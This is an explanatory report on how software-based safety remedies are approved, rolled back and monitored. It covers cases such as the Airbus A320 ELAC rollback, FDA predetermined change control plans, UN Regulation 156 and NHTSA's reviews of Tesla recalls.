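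In 2024 GM recalled 72 Bolts because their diagnostic software might have been installed incorrectly and been unable to detect defective modules, according to Justia's *CHEVROLET BOLT EV 2021* (2024). Owners would have had no way of noticing this failure. Until dealers could reinstall the software, GM advised owners to limit charging to 90 percent and park outside after charging, according to the same source. Another recall that year also concerned failed installations.

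### The Onewheel's warning buzz

In November 2022, CPSC warned people to stop using all Onewheels and said that Future Motion had refused to agree to an acceptable recall, GearJunkie reported. The company called the agency's statements "unjustified and alarmist". Ten months later, the two sides agreed on a recall in which the warning buzz was the remedy for four of the six models.

The boards already had a feature called pushback that warned riders when they were near the limit. Future Motion said the buzz would work alongside pushback so that riders "can lean back and slow down", according to NTD's *All Onewheel Electric Skateboards Recalled After Multiple Deaths*. The buzz adds a second warning to one that had not prevented the accidents. It may reach riders who miss the first, but the public recall notice gives no measurements of how often riders notice the buzz or slow down in time. Riders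 also have to install the update themselves through an app.

MPR News' *All Onewheel e-skateboards are recalled after reported deaths* (2023) reported that the two models that could not receive the warning buzz were the original Onewheel and the Onewheel+. Their owners had to dispose of them for store credit, which implies that CPSC considered a board without the buzz too dangerous to keep using. If so, the safety of the updated boards depends heavily on that warning.

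### Why some of these remedies deserve more confidence

Three days' warning helps a heart patient partly because the alert repeats. The tone sounds every four hours, so the patient has about 18 chances to hear it before a shock, whereas a Onewheel rider may have only moments. The first Tyler patient received a Therac-25 overdose in less than a second, while the operator was in another room, looking at a screen that showed too low a dose. Leveson (2017) argued in *The Therac-25* that relying on operators to detect errors and recover in time is unrealistic, especially when the machine gives them no way to do so.

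Researchers could measure how many broken Fidelis leads the alert missed because they had fractured leads to test it on. AECL could not make a similar estimate for the Therac-25 because nobody knew how many programming errors remained. A hardware interlock on the turntable blocked the beam whichever error had caused the problem, so its protection did not depend on how many errors remained.

The FDA's decisions on the two medical devices are consistent given how dangerous it would be to fix the hardware in each case. Adding interlocks to a radiation machine may interrupt treatment but does not require an operation on the patient, whereas extracting a working heart lead can kill the patient.

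GM and Future Motion could not make that argument, because replacing a battery or giving up a skateboard does not require surgery. Their remedies also received weaker oversight than the FDA gave the two medical devices.

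## Controlling changes: impact analysis, rollback and approval in advance

When the FDA reviewed AECL's plan for the Therac-25, it asked for rigorous tests of every later software change. A correction can introduce a new hazard because the parts of a program share data, memory and processor time. A new safety check, for example, may delay the command it checks. An update that Waymo sent to its driverless taxis introduced a defect, as did an Airbus update intended to make the A320 safer.

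### Change-impact analysis

Before releasing a change, a maker should do a change-impact analysis, which means working out what else the change could affect and therefore what to test again. Suppose that in the earlier pitch example the nose returns too slowly after a gust, so the programmer changes only one number in the program, raising the gain K from 0.5 to 0.6.

The next step is to trace what depends on that number. The effective slope goes from −0.5 to 0.1 + 0.6 × (−1.2) = −0.62, which is the improvement the programmer wanted. But a vane that reads 20° too high now causes 12° of unwanted elevator movement instead of 10°. If the designer has capped the movement at 2°, the computer reaches the cap at a disturbance of 3.3° instead of 4°. The stronger response may also worsen an oscillation if the computer reacts late.

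The maker then decides what to retest. A gust test alone would show only the benefits of the new gain, so the maker should also repeat the tests with a faulty vane, at the elevator's limit and at other speeds. Repeating tests that an earlier version passed, to check whether anything has stopped working, is called regression testing. Rerunning every test is safest but can be very slow, so makers often use the impact analysis to choose among them. If the analysis misses a dependency, the maker may skip the test that would have exposed the problem.

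Under long-standing FAA guidance on airborne software, engineers who change a program should check not only the lines they edited but also how much time and memory the program has left, how data moves through it, and whether the tools that build it have changed. A new compiler, for instance, can turn the same source code into different machine instructions.

Boeing's extension of MCAS did not alter the angle-of-attack sensors, but it made a false reading from them much more dangerous. An analysis that follows only the effects of a change on other parts would miss this, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted reviewers to also examine the parts that can affect the change.

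Who approves a change depends on the size of its effects. Under Part 21 of the US aviation rules, a change to an aircraft's design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs the FAA's approval. European rules make a similar distinction, and EASA lets manufacturers with an approved design organization classify changes and approve the minor ones themselves. The manufacturer therefore usually makes the first judgment about how much scrutiny its change gets. This is efficient for thousands of trivial changes, but risky if the manufacturer overlooks an important effect.

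### The A320 update and the JetBlue flight

The A320's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) presented a new ELAC software version, L104, as a way to reduce the risk of pilots losing control in flight. After certain failures, the aircraft normally falls back to a mode with fewer automatic protections. L104 limited how far pilots could raise the nose in that mode, which would delay a stall, and kept other protections working after some double failures.

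On October 30, 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising from Cancun to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a website that reproduces US accident investigators' records. The crew diverted to Tampa. France's accident investigation bureau (BEA) reported in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened as one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was handing over to another.

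Airbus found that L104 was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran on one type of computer, the ELAC B. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. In its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), sent on November 28, Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. It said the problem did not affect earlier ELAC B software or any software for a different computer, the ELAC E.

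EASA made the work compulsory the same day. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which took effect at the end of November 29, required airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before flying the aircraft again. It allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. EASA judged the danger too urgent for its full consultation process. Airbus had devised the remedy and approved the technical content of its alert under its own design authority.

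About 6,000 aircraft, roughly 60 percent of the A320 family in service, needed the change, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Technicians could load the old program onto most of them, which Airbus estimated would take three hours of labor per aircraft. About 1,000 older aircraft needed different hardware, which took longer.

Many airlines did the work overnight, and disruption was fairly small for a fleet of that size, although Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each canceled around 90 flights. By December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, Airbus told FLYER (*Solar flares trigger software glitch on Airbus A320*, 2025). In the United States, the FAA issued a matching order. Its *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need work, at an estimated labor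 cost of $255 each.

### How an older program can be safer against radiation

A high-energy particle can strike a chip and flip a single bit of data, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, whatever program is running. Software can still protect the computer from radiation because the program determines what happens after the bit flips.

Suppose a computer stores an elevator angle of 2° as the binary number 00000010. If a particle flips the second digit from the left, the number becomes 01000010, or 66. A program that keeps only one copy of the number may act on the 66, but one that keeps three copies can compare them, find that two still hold a 2, and discard the third. A flipped bit does no harm if the program never reads the data it is in.

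Dewi Daniels, a software safety engineer, explained in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that his team protected critical data on the Airbus A380's landing gear by keeping three copies of it all, one with every bit inverted. Designers also have several computers perform the same calculation and outvote one that disagrees. Airliners typically have memory that corrects its own errors, but that does not protect data inside the processor.

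Daniels offered the guess that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software did too little to protect the function's data. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in computer safety, suggested something similar in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a mailing-list post written soon after the directive. He wrote that the new version might take an action under conditions that the old version never tested for, and that corrupted data might create those conditions by accident. If either explanation is right, L103+ would be safer on the same hardware.

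Ordinary regression tests could easily miss such a weakness. A program can give the right output for every input on the ground, where radiation is much weaker than at cruising altitude, and still handle a flipped bit badly. To find the weakness, testers would have to corrupt the data deliberately or expose the computer to radiation. They would first need an impact analysis showing that the new function required such a test.

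### What remained unexplained

Airbus (2025) blamed "intense solar radiation" in its public statement. However, radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal on October 30, according to Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey, who found Airbus's wording "somewhat puzzling". The large increase came on November 11, when levels at cruising altitude briefly reached almost 10 times normal (Ryden and Dyer, 2025, *Expert comment*).

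Daniels suspects that bit flips are fairly common at cruising altitude even without a solar storm. If an ordinary bit flip caused the pitch-down, the danger was present on every flight, and grounding the aircraft during solar storms would not have been enough. Returning to L103+ worked under either explanation, if Airbus was right about the older version.

The directive described the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. Daniels wrote in May 2026 that the US investigation was still open and that Airbus had released no further details. Outsiders did not know which data had changed, why the other computer had not prevented the movement, or what part the handover between computers had played. When EASA replaced the directive, it was more definite about the software and described the problem as a susceptibility that an update had introduced. That description supports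 the rollback but does not explain how L104 passed its reviews.

### What the 2026 directive changed

EASA replaced the emergency order on July 8, 2026, after a two-week public consultation in April. The replacement, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), kept the original requirements but identified the affected computers by part number, which made the order easier to apply. It also accepted the service bulletins that Airbus had published in December 2025 as a way to comply, and gave airlines seven days from July 22 to make the related changes to their flight manuals.

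Under the emergency order, airlines could install only L103+. The most important change in the new order is that they can also install any later ELAC that Airbus's instructions allow for the aircraft, as long as it is not one of the affected computers. If Airbus produces a corrected version with L104's extra protections, airlines can therefore install it without waiting for another EASA directive, though Airbus will still need the usual approval for the new design.

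This also makes the rollback less likely to become permanent by default. Returning to the older L103+ software removed the new hazard, but it also removed protections that Airbus had added to prevent loss of control.

### When rollback is a good remedy

Rolling back to an earlier version is most useful when an update has caused the hazard and the earlier version has a good record in service. It is fast, and the maker can act before fully understanding the cause. It would not have helped the Lexus GX 460, whose original software already had the flaw, or the 737 MAX, which needed MCAS or something like it to meet the handling rules.

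The older version also has to work with everything that has changed since, and by then the hardware may be different and pilots may have trained on the newer functions. Airbus had to tell airlines to disregard certain restrictions in its parts catalog that would have blocked the exchange. EASA's new directive also refers airlines to two earlier directives with further rules on which parts they may install, so they could not choose just any older version. A maker that wants rollback as a safeguard should therefore test the return to the older version before releasing an update.

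Some airlines avoid the problem by not updating. Ostrower (2026) reported in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that US airlines kept a nearly decade-old version of the 737 MAX's flight management software because newer ones had numerous glitches. One glitch affected vertical navigation during missed landing approaches. WestJet encountered it in November 2024, and the FAA decided in October 2026 that it was not a safety risk because pilots kept full control and the cockpit indications were clear. Staying on an old version may be sensible for one airline, but it also means missing any improvements in the newer versions. Operators of the MAX 7 and MAX 10 cannot make the same choice because those aircraft rely on the latest versions.

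### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Aviation regulators normally assess a significant design change once the manufacturer has developed it. The FDA can also approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Without this advance approval, a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new marketing application. That requirement suits a pacemaker better than a program that reads medical images, because the program's maker may want to retrain it several times a year.

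The maker can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, described these plans as particularly useful for AI-enabled devices, which developers may design to evolve over time. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for such devices in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is dated August 2025. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the agency also published draft guidance in August 2024 that extends these plans to devices without AI.

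StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the three required parts of a plan. Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays:

- The description of modifications sets out exactly what the company may change. It might allow retraining on images from new models of X-ray machine.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It might require the new version to find at least 95 percent of collapsed lungs in a set of images kept out of training, and to do no worse than the old version on any existing machine.
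- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. Better results on new machines might come with more false alarms on old ones, for example, and the company has to explain how its tests would reveal that.

If a retrained version finds only 93 percent, the company may not release it under the plan. If it passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. The protocol matters most here because it commits the company to a pass mark before anyone knows the results. A company that chose its tests afterward could pick one that its new version happened to pass.

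Changes outside the plan still need the usual FDA review. In the example, these would include detecting a different disease or reading children's X-rays when the FDA had cleared the software only for adults. The guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan replaces only the new submission for the changes it covers, so if an update corrects a risk to health, the maker must still report the correction to the FDA under Part 806.

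A plan suits routine improvement much better than an emergency, because a company can foresee that it will retrain its software but can rarely describe the remedy for a design flaw it has not yet found.

### Vehicle updates under UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 focuses more on how a carmaker manages software updates than on any single update. It took effect in January 2021. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it.

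A carmaker must first show an approval authority that it has a sound system for managing software updates. The authority's certificate lasts at most three years. The law then requires the carmaker to analyse the impact of each update by identifying the target vehicles, confirming that the update is compatible with their hardware and software, and working out which other systems depend on the one being changed. The carmaker must also record whether the update affects anything the authority approved, or adds or alters a function.

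If an update affects approved characteristics, the carmaker must go back to the authority before releasing it, and may need an extension of the approval or a new one. Otherwise it can release the update under its own certified process. An identification number lets inspectors check which approved software a vehicle should have.

The regulation also sets rules for over-the-air updates. The vehicle must have enough power to finish the update, and the driver must receive information about it beforehand. If installation fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This safeguard is narrower than the A320 rollback because it covers only updates that fail to install. It would not apply to an update that installs correctly but makes the brakes behave badly.

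### China's rules on remote updates that fix defects

China's rules deal more directly with remote updates that correct defects. In November 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees recalls, told carmakers that a remote update to eliminate a defect is a recall. The maker must file a recall plan with the regulator. If the update fails to eliminate the defect or creates a new one, the maker must recall the vehicles again.

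Treating the update as a recall makes it harder for a carmaker to fix a dangerous fault quietly among routine improvements. NHTSA raised a similar concern about Tesla's separate Autopilot updates. The duty to recall again makes the carmaker responsible for the update's side effects as well as the original defect.

China's industry ministry separately requires carmakers to file remote updates before sending them out. If an update changes technical parameters that the ministry approved for the vehicle, the maker must first get the product change approved. Since January 2026, a mandatory national standard, GB 44496, has set technical requirements for software updates on new vehicle types, many of them similar to those in UN Regulation 156.

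### What each approach requires before release

The approaches differ mainly in whether the regulator examines the update, the maker's process or only a filing:

| Approach | What the maker must do before release | Who decides on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Major aircraft design change | Show that the changed aircraft, and whatever the change affects, meets the rules | The aviation authority |
| FDA change control plan | Show that the change is in the plan and passes the tests the plan sets | The maker, within limits the FDA approved earlier |
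| UN Regulation 156 | Have a certified update process and assess each update's effects | The maker, unless the update affects approved characteristics |
| Chinese recall by remote update | File a recall plan, and get approval if the update changes approved parameters | The maker, under the regulator's supervision |
| US vehicle recall | File a report that describes the defect and the remedy | The maker |

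The FDA can agree on a numerical pass mark before the tests, an advantage that neither set of vehicle rules offers. UN Regulation 156 covers far more kinds of change, but a certificate for a good process gives only indirect evidence that a particular update is safe.

### Does advance approval cover only the changes that someone foresaw?

Critics can fairly object that advance approval covers only foreseen changes, while the most dangerous problems are usually unexpected. A plan for the X-ray software, for example, could not have specified the remedy for an unknown flaw. Defenders can reply that changes outside the plan still go through ordinary review, so they get no less scrutiny than before, and that reviewers who spend less time on routine retraining have more time for unusual cases.

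The reply works for unforeseen changes but not for the unforeseen effects of planned ones. Airbus planned L104 carefully and described its functions in advance, but L104 introduced a susceptibility that nobody seems to have looked for. A medical device could likewise pass every test in its plan and fail in a way the tests did not cover. Narrow plans reduce this danger because small changes usually have fewer side effects, but they cannot remove it.

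An update can also cause problems even when it works as intended. Doctors learn when to trust a program and when to double-check it, and those habits may not suit the next version. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss cases in which the same input produces a different output after an update and the user cannot tell why. They argue that disclosing every change would overwhelm users, so developers should disclose the changes that matter to how people rely on the system. A plan that tests only the program's accuracy would miss this problem.

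Advance approval is reasonable when the permitted change is narrow, the tests measure the relevant harm and the maker can quickly restore the previous version. It is poorly suited to urgent corrections of faults whose cause nobody yet understands. In the A320's case, a rollback under a regulator's order was the better choice, even though airlines lost some of the protection they had just installed.

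## Monitoring after acceptance, and how much data shows that a fix worked

Airbus's L104 software passed its reviews, and its weakness was discovered only after an A320 had pitched down with passengers on board. Regulators therefore keep collecting information after a remedy goes into use. Much of it covers how many units have the new software and how many people have complained, neither of which directly shows whether the hazard is gone.

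### What regulators watch

The FAA calls its monitoring process continued operational safety. Anyone can report a malfunction or defect to the FAA, and 14 CFR 21.3 requires aircraft manufacturers to report certain kinds. Specialists then judge how urgent the problem is by investigating possible causes, talking to the aircraft's designers and checking past cases. They can skip steps when necessary.

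After the 737 MAX crashes, a special committee of the US Transportation Department recommended that aircraft operators also monitor leading indicators, which are early signs that an assumption in the manufacturer's safety analysis is wrong. For the original MCAS, an airline might have tracked how long its crews took to respond to unexpected trim movements. The FAA left the recommendation for future policy.

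Carmakers must send NHTSA eight quarterly reports on each recall and then three annual ones, according to the agency's letter to Tesla, *Loss of Power Steering Assist* (2025). These reports give the number of cars repaired. To learn whether the repair works, NHTSA relies largely on complaints from owners and data from the maker. In January 2026, for example, it opened a recall query on 26 reports of heavy steering after a recall repair. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists those reports.

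Since 2021 a standing order has also required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because some of its reports appeared to be late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Part 803 of title 21 requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report. The FDA publishes the reports but warns that they cannot by themselves establish how often an event happens or whether the rate has changed. Many events go unreported, and the reports don't show how much people use the device.

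### Installing a fix and showing that it works

By the first quarter of 2026, Tesla had remedied 99.9 percent of the cars in a recall for loss of power steering (375,713 of 376,241), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026). An earlier Tesla recall for reduced steering assistance had reached 92 percent almost five years after the first letters to owners, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 20V062* (2026).

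A completion rate measures only how far a remedy has spread. If Tesla had sent those cars a patch that did nothing, the rate would still have been 99.9 percent. Suppose a share c of units gets the remedy and it prevents a share e of failures. The share of the original risk that remains is then

1 − c·e

A patch that reaches 99.9 percent of cars and prevents half of the failures in those cars leaves 50 percent of the risk. A new part that reaches only 65 percent of cars but prevents 95 percent of the failures in them leaves 38 percent. The patch's wide reach is therefore a strong argument for it only if somebody has measured what share of failures it prevents in the cars that receive it.

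Completion reports can also start too late to be of much use. Tesla began sending the steering update in October 2023 but did not file the recall until February 2025. By January 2025, 99 percent of the cars already had the update, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-092* (2025). The quarterly reports that followed recorded only 230 more cars.

### How long a clean record has to be

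Suppose incidents happen independently at a constant average rate r. Let n be the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which an incident could happen, measured in weeks, miles, flight hours or anything else that suits the product. The probability of seeing no incidents at all is

e^(−rn)

If incidents occur at an average rate of r per week, the probability of seeing none in n weeks falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. If n weeks pass without an incident, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, the probability of seeing no incidents in that time would be below 5 percent.

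If a defect caused an average of 1.5 incidents a week before a patch, and the maker says the patch has made them 10 times rarer, the new rate would be 0.15 a week. After n weeks without an incident, the 95% upper limit on the weekly rate is about 3/n, so it takes about 20 weeks without an incident to support the claim. Two such weeks are enough to show that the rate has fallen at all, because 3/2 = 1.5, so the maker can have good evidence of an improvement long before anyone knows how large it is.

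Even one incident makes the wait considerably longer:

| Incidents since the patch | 95 percent upper bound on the rate | Weeks needed to show a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 20 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 32 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 42 |

The test often rejects good patches. If a patch made incidents exactly 10 times rarer, there would still be about three in 20 weeks, and the patch would almost always fail. A patch that made them 100 times rarer would pass about three times in four. A regulator should therefore set the length of the trial and the number of incidents it will allow in advance. Otherwise the maker can restart the trial after each incident until it completes one without any.

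### Failures too rare to count

The limit for a major failure is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and 300,000 hours without one would show that the limit is met. The fleet in the earlier example, 1,000 aircraft that together fly three million hours a year, flies that many hours in about five weeks. The fleet would need 10 years without a hazardous failure to show that the limit of 10⁻⁷ is met, and 1,000 years without a catastrophic failure to show the same for that category.

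A clean safety record is very weak evidence about rare, catastrophic failures. The 737 MAX carried passengers for about 17 months before the Lion Air crash, and every aircraft had the flaw the whole time. The case for the rewritten software has to rest on its design, on analysis and on tests that deliberately feed it false sensor readings, because no airline will fly enough hours to prove it safe.

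Regulators can learn more from precursors, the less serious events that come before an accident and are frequent enough to be counted. The false MCAS activation on the flight before the Lion Air accident was one. Doctors could judge Medtronic's lead software by counting unnecessary shocks, without waiting for deaths.

The weakness of this method is that a patch may change the precursor without changing the danger. For example, if an update makes a warning light come on less often, owners will report fewer warnings even if the part it monitors fails as often as before.

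### Why a falling count can mislead

The rule of three assumes that only the patch has changed, which is rarely true of a product in everyday use. Suppose drivers use an automatic parking feature a million times in a year and report 30 collisions. In the year after a patch, wary drivers use it only 250,000 times and report 10. The count has fallen by two-thirds, but the rate has risen from 30 to 40 per million uses. Exposure also shrinks when the weakest units fail early and owners replace them, because the remaining units were less likely to fail.

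News of an investigation first inflates the complaint count by prompting people to report incidents from months earlier. Complaints then drop as the coverage fades, so a manufacturer that releases a patch at the height of the coverage will seem to have solved the problem even if the patch is useless.

Under-reporting matters more if owners report a smaller share of incidents after an update than before it. An owner who has read that the update fixed the problem may not bother to report the next incident, or may attribute it to something else.

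The best protection against all of this is to compare units with and without the patch over the same period, as researchers did with the Fidelis download, so that both groups are exposed to the same news and weather. Over-the-air updates make such comparisons easy because makers often release them in stages and could choose at random which cars go first, though the stages would have to be short if the defect could kill.

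### Tesla's power steering

NHTSA closed three investigations in 2026 after Tesla changed the cars' software, and the field data differed considerably among them. The power-steering investigation went furthest, starting as a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA's first stage, in July 2023 and becoming a more thorough engineering analysis in February 2024.

By then NHTSA had 2,388 complaints about 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars. *ODI Resume* (2024), the NHTSA summary that opened the second stage, shows that only 124 came to the agency from owners and the rest from Tesla's records. Some drivers found the steering wheel hard to turn, and others could not turn it at all. Over 50 cars were allegedly towed. Tesla found that excess voltage could overstress components on the steering circuit board, and its update prevents that. Tesla estimated that about 1 percent of the recalled cars had the defect.

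Tesla and the owners gave different accounts of the danger. Tesla said that the power steering is designed to keep working while the car is moving, so it can fail only after the car stops, and that it knew of no related crashes. Most owners who gave a speed in their complaints reported one between 5 and 35 mph, and one driver reported being unable to turn the wheel at 75 mph. NHTSA linked the problem to one crash, in which a driver could not complete a right turn and hit another vehicle. Some drivers may have noticed the loss only after they started moving again, since it continues after a stop, but that is unlikely to explain a failure at 75 mph.

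The recall did not settle this disagreement. Tesla made it after a regulator outside the United States had pressed for one, and Tesla's *Revised Chronology of the Defect Determination for SB-25-00-004* states that the recall was not a response to NHTSA's investigation. NHTSA closed the case on June 25, 2026 (NHTSA, *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US safety agency ends power steering probe into 376,000 Tesla EVs* reported that it did so in view of the recall. The Chinese outlet Jiemian News's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026) reported that complaints had fallen markedly after the update and that the agency would keep monitoring the remedy.

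The closing document lists 128 complaints from owners. The 2024 summary gives two totals, 115 and 124, so the list grew by at most 13 in more than two years. The rate of new complaints fell steeply, which is consistent with the update working.

It does not show how much of the fall came from the update. If only about one car in 100 was vulnerable, many of those cars may already have failed and received new steering racks. The opening of the investigation had probably also prompted complaints. Tesla's recall report lists 3,012 warranty claims in total but does not give separate failure rates for cars with and without the update, although for more than a year some cars had it and others did not. The update also came too late for boards that were already damaged. Several owners said restarting the car helped for a while, but the problem kept coming back until they got a new rack.

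### Tesla's unexpected braking

The second investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, after reports of sudden slowing for no visible reason while cruise control or Autopilot was on. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. Some of Tesla's data matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the case.

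NHTSA had received 314 complaints from owners when it opened its investigation of unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles on February 16, 2022. Tesla released updates aimed at the problem that month and the next. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, and it closed the case on June 29, 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency cited this drop and the low hazard to drivers.

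The timing of the complaints does not fit the updates well, however. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints from owners in total. If its yearly figures count the same kind of complaint, about 800 of them arrived between mid-February 2022 and the end of 2023, a period almost entirely after the updates. Some of those owners may have been describing older incidents, since NHTSA found that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and news stories. People eventually stopped complaining, but the data are not enough to determine whether this was because of the 2022 updates, later software, fading publicity or drivers giving up on cruise control.

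The evidence about severity is much better. Tesla's records brought the total to 25,900 reports, and NHTSA identified no collisions among them. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision was below about one in 8,600 reported incidents, provided that drivers who crashed were as likely to report the incident as drivers who did not. NHTSA also noted that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a crash.

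### Tesla's Smart Summon

Smart Summon lets an owner move a parked car a short distance with a phone app. NHTSA investigated about 2.59 million cars that had it and found 159 incidents, including 97 crashes (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). Nobody reported an injury, and almost all the damage was minor. The cars mostly hit parking gates, short posts or the car in the next space, often early in a session, when the owner could not see all around the car in the app.

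Tesla sent out six updates during the investigation. Four improved the detection of blocked cameras, which had contributed to two crashes in snowy parking lots. The fifth followed an incident in which a car failed to yield to a gate arm. The sixth, in November 2025, improved object detection more generally, so it may do more about the common kind of crash than the first four.

NHTSA's summary gives no crash rates from before and after the updates, so it doesn't show whether they worked. The agency closed the case on April 3, 2026, because incidents were rare and minor. Owners had used the feature millions of times, and a fraction of 1 percent of sessions had led to an incident.

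Those figures provide only limited support for the decision. With no injuries in 97 crashes, the upper bound on the injury rate is still about 3 percent, or one injury in every 32 crashes. All the crashes so far involved objects rather than pedestrians or cyclists, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if a small child walked behind the car.

### What it means to close an investigation

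NHTSA ended its summary of the braking case by saying that closing it "does not constitute a finding" that the cars have no safety defect. The Smart Summon summary has almost the same sentence, and in both cases the agency kept the right to act later. A maker that cites either closure as proof that its patch worked is overstating what NHTSA concluded.

NHTSA examines a patch more closely when the harm is worse. It had also been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system copes with poor visibility, and had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In March 2026 it upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, CNA reported. Tesla had already changed how the system detects poor camera visibility. NHTSA (2026) said it would examine when Tesla made those changes, what they can do and how the company had assessed their effect on safety.

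## Software recalls that the US road regulator reopened

NHTSA closed its investigations of Tesla's steering, braking and Smart Summon without asking for a different remedy. It had more doubts about three other recalls that relied on software, and opened a recall query into each: Tesla's for Autopilot, Waymo's for driverless taxis that passed stopped school buses, and Ford's for fuel injectors that could crack.

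### How a recall query starts and what it can demand

NHTSA can open a recall query without an accident. Its staff reviewed Ford's remedy on paper and doubted it. The opening summary, *Under hood fires caused by fuel leak* (NHTSA, 2024), lists no fires or complaints. The agency posted its documents two days after the recall became public, which was unusually fast, according to DRG News (2024). The Tesla and Waymo queries began later, after incidents in vehicles that already had the new software.

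Once a query is open, NHTSA can demand information under section 30166 of title 49. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24-008* (2024) required Ford to hand over every test and analysis related to the defect, including drafts. Ford also had to summarize the tests that had validated the remedy, the alternatives it had considered and any cost-benefit analysis behind its choice. NHTSA asked some very specific questions that an aviation authority would have wanted answered before it accepted the software, such as how far the fuel pressure must drop before the software reacts and how much time passes between a crack and its detection.

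A company that doesn't answer an NHTSA information request can face civil penalties. NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), lists them as up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA can close a query because it is satisfied with the remedy or because the maker has agreed to a new recall, as Ford did. If the maker refuses, the agency can begin the formal process of ordering it to act. Safety experts said NHTSA could make Tesla limit where Autopilot works, or disable it until Tesla had a fix, according to *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (Krisher, 2024). Under Honigman's narrower reading of the law, the agency could order only a replacement or refund, so the threat of an order may be more useful in negotiation than in court.

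### Tesla Autopilot: warnings for inattentive drivers

Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles. Krisher reported that by the end of the investigation, NHTSA had found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse by the driver had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

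Designers can be expected to guard against foreseeable misuse. Tesla partly accepted this in its recall report of December 12, 2023, where it conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla held that the controls on drivers needed strengthening, but it did not restrict Autopilot to the limited-access highways for which, according to safety advocates, it had designed the system. The update was supposed to give drivers more warnings on roads with intersections. It also added a more pronounced slowdown when Autopilot disengages, to alert drivers that they are in charge again, but drivers had to turn that function on themselves.

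NHTSA opened its query into 2,031,220 cars on April 25, 2024. It cited 20 crashes since the update, and its opening summary lists no injuries or deaths from them. These crashes, over about four months, do not by themselves show that the remedy failed, because even a good remedy would probably leave some crashes and NHTSA did not say how far people had driven on Autopilot in that time.

The agency's own examination was more damaging. In an 18-page letter to Tesla, investigators wrote that they could not find a difference between the warnings to pay attention before and after the update. A distracted driver is unlikely to respond to a change that investigators could not find when they looked for it. The investigators also planned to check whether the warnings were adequate when something covers the driver-monitoring camera.

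NHTSA also asked how many drivers had turned on the new slowdown, since an optional function protects only the people who use it.

The letter also asked how Tesla had used the science of human behavior, which employees worked on it, and whether their jobs still existed. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with. Missy Cummings of George Mason University raised a more basic problem. Her research found that once a system takes over the steering, many drivers rely on it too much and stop concentrating, which can happen even when their eyes are on the road.

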